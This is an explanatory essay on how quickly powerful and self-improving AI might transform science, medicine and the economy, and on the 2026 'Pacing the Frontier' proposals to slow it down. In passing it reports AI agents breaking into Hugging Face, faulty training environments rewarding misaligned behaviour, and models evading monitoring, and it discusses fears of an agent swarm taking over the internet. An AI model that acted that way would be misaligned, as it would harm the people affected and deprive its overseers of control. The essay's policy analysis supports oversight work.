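Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could defeat most diseases within about ten years of becoming powerful enough. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They disagree about what holds the benefits back. AI that improves itself could bring cures much sooner if the main obstacle is a shortage of intelligence, but if people mainly need time to test new things and reorganise their work, faster AI research would do less good than its builders hope.

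### Amodei's compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work by itself for weeks, and its owner can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay is about what happens once such a system exists, so its argument doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which is only one way to build it.

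Amodei estimates that the system would give biology 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique such as CRISPR, which lets scientists edit genes. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time.

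He limits his estimate to tenfold because research needs more than intelligence, just as an air force with no planes left gains little from extra pilots. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so he is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one. But he expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

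Amodei's examples are good evidence that biologists have missed opportunities, but they don't show how many remain. As in the economists' growth models, discoveries may get harder to find once AI has made the easy ones. Some of his predictions also need more than a compressed century. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. A hundred years at that rate would cut them by 87 percent, and the 95 percent cut that he thinks possible would take almost 150 years. He also calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that gain came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, as he admits, which makes it weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing.

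Amodei doesn't take the good outcome for granted. In his January 2026 sequel about the dangers of the same technology, he calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to handle such power (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### Building self-improving AI on purpose

Richard Socher, who used to run AI research at the software company Salesforce, founded Recursive Superintelligence with seven other researchers to build AI that improves itself. "AI is code. And now, AI can code," he says in *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in The Star. The company had fewer than 30 employees when it was valued at more than $4 billion. Its founders hope to eventually use the technology for drug discovery and other biological research, but Socher expects it to take years to build.

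This plan is attractive because one success could benefit every field that depends on research. Socher's remark about code explains why an AI system might be able to rewrite its own program, but not why the new version would be better at biology. A computer can test many changes to a program in minutes, while biologists may need months to learn whether an idea about cells is right. The founders' plan therefore depends on skill at AI research carrying over to other sciences. Anthropic expects it to, but participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues described disagreed about whether it would.

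### From invention to reorganised work

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. They describe a series of stages, each with its own speed limit.

The chain starts when researchers invent a method such as the large language model. Companies then have to turn it into a product. An AI model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, as Narayanan pointed out in a World Bank talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The product also has to be reliable, because if one in twenty of its legal citations is made up, a lawyer has to check them all.

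Next, people have to adopt the product, which means learning what it does well and when to distrust it. They do this more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Finally, organisations have to change how they work, and governments may have to change the law. The largest gains usually come from this last stage.

Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, but that took decades. An article published by the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy. If a sector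 that makes up 2 percent of the economy becomes 50 percent more productive, total output rises by only 1 percent.

Self-improvement mainly speeds up invention. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot overcome outside limits by improving its own design. For example, an AI system that redesigned itself every night would still have to wait for a hospital committee that meets once a month.

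The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a motor could not show a factory owner how to rearrange the factory. AI can train its users, plan a new workflow and draft the paperwork for a regulator, so it could speed up the later stages as well. How much this helps depends on why those stages are slow. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. Better advice would not fix that, because many organisations have to agree to change together.

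In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research organisation, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani. Their guide had said the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but Kapoor and colleagues now take it seriously enough to plan regular tests of progress towards it. They still hold the same view of what sets the pace of change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise "technological determinism", the view that superintelligence will overcome such delays, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is unfair to Amodei, who names many of the same obstacles and rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in days. He thinks AI could get around enough of these obstacles in five to ten years to transform medicine, while Narayanan and Kapoor think change on this scale takes decades.

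### Mathematics: solved problems and understanding

Mathematics should suit Amodei's account better than almost any other field, because a proof doesn't require cells, patients or factories. AI solved famous problems within months in 2026. But on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that AI companies' race to solve such problems was harming the field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

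In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), the medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. When a person solves a famous problem, other mathematicians usually spend years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student can learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas become tools for everyone decades or centuries later. AI can shorten the search for a proof without shortening the rest of this process, much as an invention can exist long before anyone reorganises work around it.

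Besides delay, the medallists worry that companies often rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the new ideas or crediting earlier work. They also worry about education, because teachers give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and that purpose is lost if a machine supplies the answer. AI could therefore produce more theorems while leaving fewer people able to understand them.

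More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, but not all mathematicians agreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks machine-made proofs would give people more tools to build on.

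A true result can be useful before anyone understands it. An engineer can use a faster algorithm once someone has proved that it gives correct answers. But a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians little help in deciding what to study next.

In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters most but blames universities as well as companies. Universities have long rewarded researchers for the number of papers they publish, so they were treating output as a proxy for understanding before AI became so good at producing papers. The medallists say that AI could speed up understanding, and that the result will depend largely on the people who control the technology. For example, a company could train its models to explain proofs as well as find them.

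### Medicine: diagnosis, trials and patients

Doctors have had years to adapt to AI that reads scans. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and that they don't base this on any known skill at which radiologists beat AI. This counts against Hinton's prediction about jobs, but patients may still have benefited. The economist Ilian Mihov, quoted in 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), says that radiologists who use AI handle far more scans and that hospitals want more radiologists as a result.

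New drugs take longer to reach patients because companies have to test them on people. Suppose AI raises the number of good drugs entering trials to ten a year. After a decade, patients will have about 20 of these drugs if trials and approval take eight years, or about 90 if they take one year. Amodei's timetable therefore depends on faster trials as well as faster discovery.

He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statisticians can show why this matters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug's benefit, a simple trial with two equal groups needs roughly

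patients in each group = 16 / *d*²,

where *d* is the average benefit, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between patients). A weak drug with a *d* of 0.1 needs about 1,600 patients in each group, whereas a strong one with a *d* of 0.5 needs only 64. If AI finds drugs that work much better, companies can prove that they work with much smaller trials.

Safety is harder to establish this way. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 64 people has only about a 6 percent chance of including even one such case. Anthropic concedes that some harms also take years to appear, however many patients take part. Amodei hopes that better laboratory models will reduce the need for human trials, but researchers would first have to check that those models predict what happens in people.

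Amodei's best example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months. They worked very well, as his argument requires. But governments also paid companies to overlap steps they would normally run in sequence, and the virus was spreading so quickly that researchers soon saw who was protected. The vaccines are good evidence that people can shorten trials a great deal when they badly want to, but weaker evidence that a better drug alone would shorten them, especially for a disease that develops slowly, such as Alzheimer's.

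Amodei's account can be tested before cures appear. If he is right, the rate of discoveries as important as CRISPR should rise from about one a year to about ten soon after powerful AI arrives, long before most patients benefit.

### What has reached the economy so far

The effects of AI on the American economy have come mostly from building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because about three quarters of the spending goes to imports. These estimates measure the effect of the spending itself, which would have been about the same if the machines had been useless.

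Productivity, the amount people produce per hour of work, is a better guide to whether AI is useful. Furman sees signs that AI is raising it, but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds only small effects so far. They note that productivity growth mostly picked up before generative AI spread, and that most firms use AI very little or not at all. Even so, they think large and lasting gains are likely.

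Furman thinks AI can do much more than these figures might suggest. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, and in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. Like the Fields medallists, he worries about young people who learn a profession by doing work that AI can now do.

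Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts the gap between ability and results. Furman told 冯 in July that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to gain a lot from AI. Most had not used it on a large scale, and some had become less productive because they were paying staff to experiment. If a tenth of the economy became 20 percent more productive and another tenth became 10 percent less productive, total output would rise by only 1 percent.

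Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After 20 years, people would produce about 22 percent more per hour than they would have at the old rate. At 10 percent a year, they would produce almost seven times as much as they do now. The increase Furman expects would be large by historical standards, but far short of a compressed century.

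The small gains so far are consistent with Amodei's prediction, because its five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists. Today's systems meet part of his description of powerful AI. They can prove famous theorems but still fall short on much ordinary professional work. The small gains do suggest, however, that adoption is slow even when the technology is good. At Anthropic, for example, staff now produce far more ideas, tools and plans with Claude than the company can pursue.

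Furman thinks firms use only a small part of what current models can do, and expects productivity to rise even if the models stop improving. In most offices, then, self-improving AI would add little for now. It would matter more for problems nobody has solved, such as how to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

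## The call by AI company employees for a means to slow down (July 2026)

Many of the people who expect the greatest benefits from AI also want a way to slow it down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that "they don't want a pause".

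More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. They included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

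*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories that a GitHub user made on 28 July, has 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, and nearly a quarter were anonymous. Some signatories were recruiters, salespeople or network engineers. We can't tell from the list what share of AI researchers agree, because people who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or not yet heard of the call. The signatories' comments carry a notice that they are personal and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

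### Why no company slows down alone

The signatories' argument has five steps:

1. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. Automation might make AI improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it.
3. Companies, governments and society may therefore need to buy time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight.
4. Competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.
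5. The tools for slowing down together do not exist.

They conclude that governments should start developing those tools now.

The first two steps are uncertain, but the argument requires only a real chance that they are right. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, writes that deliberate pacing is a potentially extreme measure that may never be necessary, but that nobody can safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Preparing a system for restricting AI carries its own risk, however, because a government could misuse it.

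The fourth step is a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first company:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Racing scores one point more than slowing down, whatever the rival does. If the rival faces the same choice, both race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down is worth little unless someone can enforce it.

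But if a company thinks racing is dangerous even for the winner, the 4 might be a 2. It would then prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too, and the main obstacle would be not knowing what the rival wants. A public statement would change very little in the first case, but some signatories seem to have the second in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thinks coordination becomes possible once people in the United States, China and the companies see that the others want to slow down too.

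Companies may also need the government's permission. Stephanie Chan of Google lists antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, among the obstacles to coordination.

### What the signatories disagree about

The comments in akrolsmir's copy show large disagreements. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't believe the pace is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

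They also disagree about who should act. Schulman would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, arguing that the risks are too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the tools will not be "expansive or excessive", and isn't sure that automated research is the right thing to target.

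Two signatories worry about who would hold power. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines writes that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced abilities into private systems, where few people could examine them. Many of the researchers Field interviewed already expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves.

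Even the word "pacing" is unclear. Lauren Deason of Meta supports the effort but asks for much more clarity about what pacing means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean shifting effort towards safety research, without doing less research overall. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability are created, in a given country or worldwide. The shift Atwood describes might not change when such systems are created. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but not that they would agree on when to use it or what it should involve. Field's interviewees were similarly divided over red lines.

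### What a verified slowdown would need

Anthropic had set out the practical difficulties of a pause in its June essay. Several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. They would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Each would also need a way to check that the others had stopped.

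In August, Anthropic privately estimated that its speed-up was just below the early-warning threshold in its own safety policy, while METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold. If a worldwide pause depended on such a figure, someone independent should make the final ruling rather than the company with the most to lose.

Anthropic writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Satellites can photograph both silos and data centres, but a silo has one purpose, while the chips in a data centre can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Inspectors would need to find out what the computers were doing, preferably without learning the company's secrets.

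A company would be tempted to cheat because whoever continues while the others pause could take the lead. How much it gains depends on how quickly the others notice. Suppose every company agrees to work at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed. It gains six months of progress on its rivals if inspectors take a year to find out, but only about two weeks if they take a month, which may not be worth the risk of a penalty. Imperfect inspection can still be useful if it is fast.

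Countries have built such systems before. Anthropic's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. But Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to develop, and thinks there won't be that much time with AI. A single company could pause immediately without a treaty, but Anthropic thinks this would achieve much less, because it would mainly change which company was in the lead.

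### Amodei's plan, and why others want more

By September, Amodei wanted more than the option to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must increase AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build the next generation. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. It hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

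His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, as some banks must give regulators. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

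Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

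Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead outlines a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. This would lengthen the delay between rounds of improvement. In Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear reactor, the delay between rounds largely determined how fast the reactor could run.

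Such a rule may have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The first delay is about as long as a single waiting period, probably because engineers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which Lifland expects to delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company keeps it up throughout. These estimates come from his group's own model and are very uncertain.

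Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If another year or two is enough, democratic countries might be able to slow down for long enough by themselves. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown without China would be too short. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts such claims without arguing for them. Lifland's estimate is also hard to check, since nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence.

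Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, want to halt development. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, a slower race would still end in everyone's death. But a worldwide halt would need most of the same inspections as a slowdown, so they too have reason to want the tools the signatories ask for.

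Other critics object specifically to handing over control. A physicist told the Associated Press in September 2026 that full autonomy is "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand the controls to a self-improving system that isn't clearly aligned. Amodei largely agrees, calling it dangerous and ill-advised for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He and these critics differ over how close to that point it is safe to go.

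### The case against slowing down

Some scientists doubt that there is much to fear yet. In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no one should worry about controlling AI smarter than people until someone has a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He meant that language models lack an animal's understanding of the physical world. That is a good reason to doubt that they will soon take over physical work such as plumbing, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can do AI research, which happens mostly on computers. LeCun also made the remark before AI wrote most of the code at frontier companies.

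Another objection is that China would overtake anyone who slowed down. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who signed the statement, insists that the United States keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. The signatories respond by asking for an international effort, but that works only if China takes part and others can check that it complies. Michael Thiessen of Google, another signatory, points out that China has said it wants to collaborate on safety. However, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that by September the response from China included the charge that pacing was a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gives some grounds for that suspicion, since it asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. The two countries have at least taken a small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

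Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and about to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the statement, had already responded to such suspicions in July. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. He may well be right about his colleagues, but their sincerity doesn't settle the objection from Karpf, who allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. A sincere person can still favour rules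 that suit their employer. That is a reason for someone outside the companies to write the rules, and the signatories have at least asked a government to help.

### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

In November, two of the signatories began to discuss what a limit might actually measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes a measure called perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct words in a passage probabilities of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

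perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the first word of a two-word passage a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He suggests that companies could each adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measures, and promise not to pass a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. To start the process, he published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity accounts for better algorithms.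 If algorithms become three times as efficient, a company can train a much better model with the same compute, but the model's perplexity will be lower. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they would loosen the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve.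 They would apply the limits even to a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They go further than those who would allow any clearly aligned system.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit can be useful even if it moves. But a movable limit is only as strict as the test for moving it, and competing companies will want an easy test.

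Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that such a limit would not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

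His second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A faulty environment rewards the model for something its designers didn't want, which is the problem of purpose that Wiener described in 1960.

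In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much Kaplan's first objection matters. At the same perplexity, models whose weights anyone can download still improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of frontier companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. At Anthropic, where METR thinks the pace of progress has recently doubled, that would only restore the earlier pace. The effect might be even smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the other stages of training.

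Kaplan would therefore track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is closest to what worried the signatories in July, but METR's audit of Anthropic showed that it is very hard to measure.
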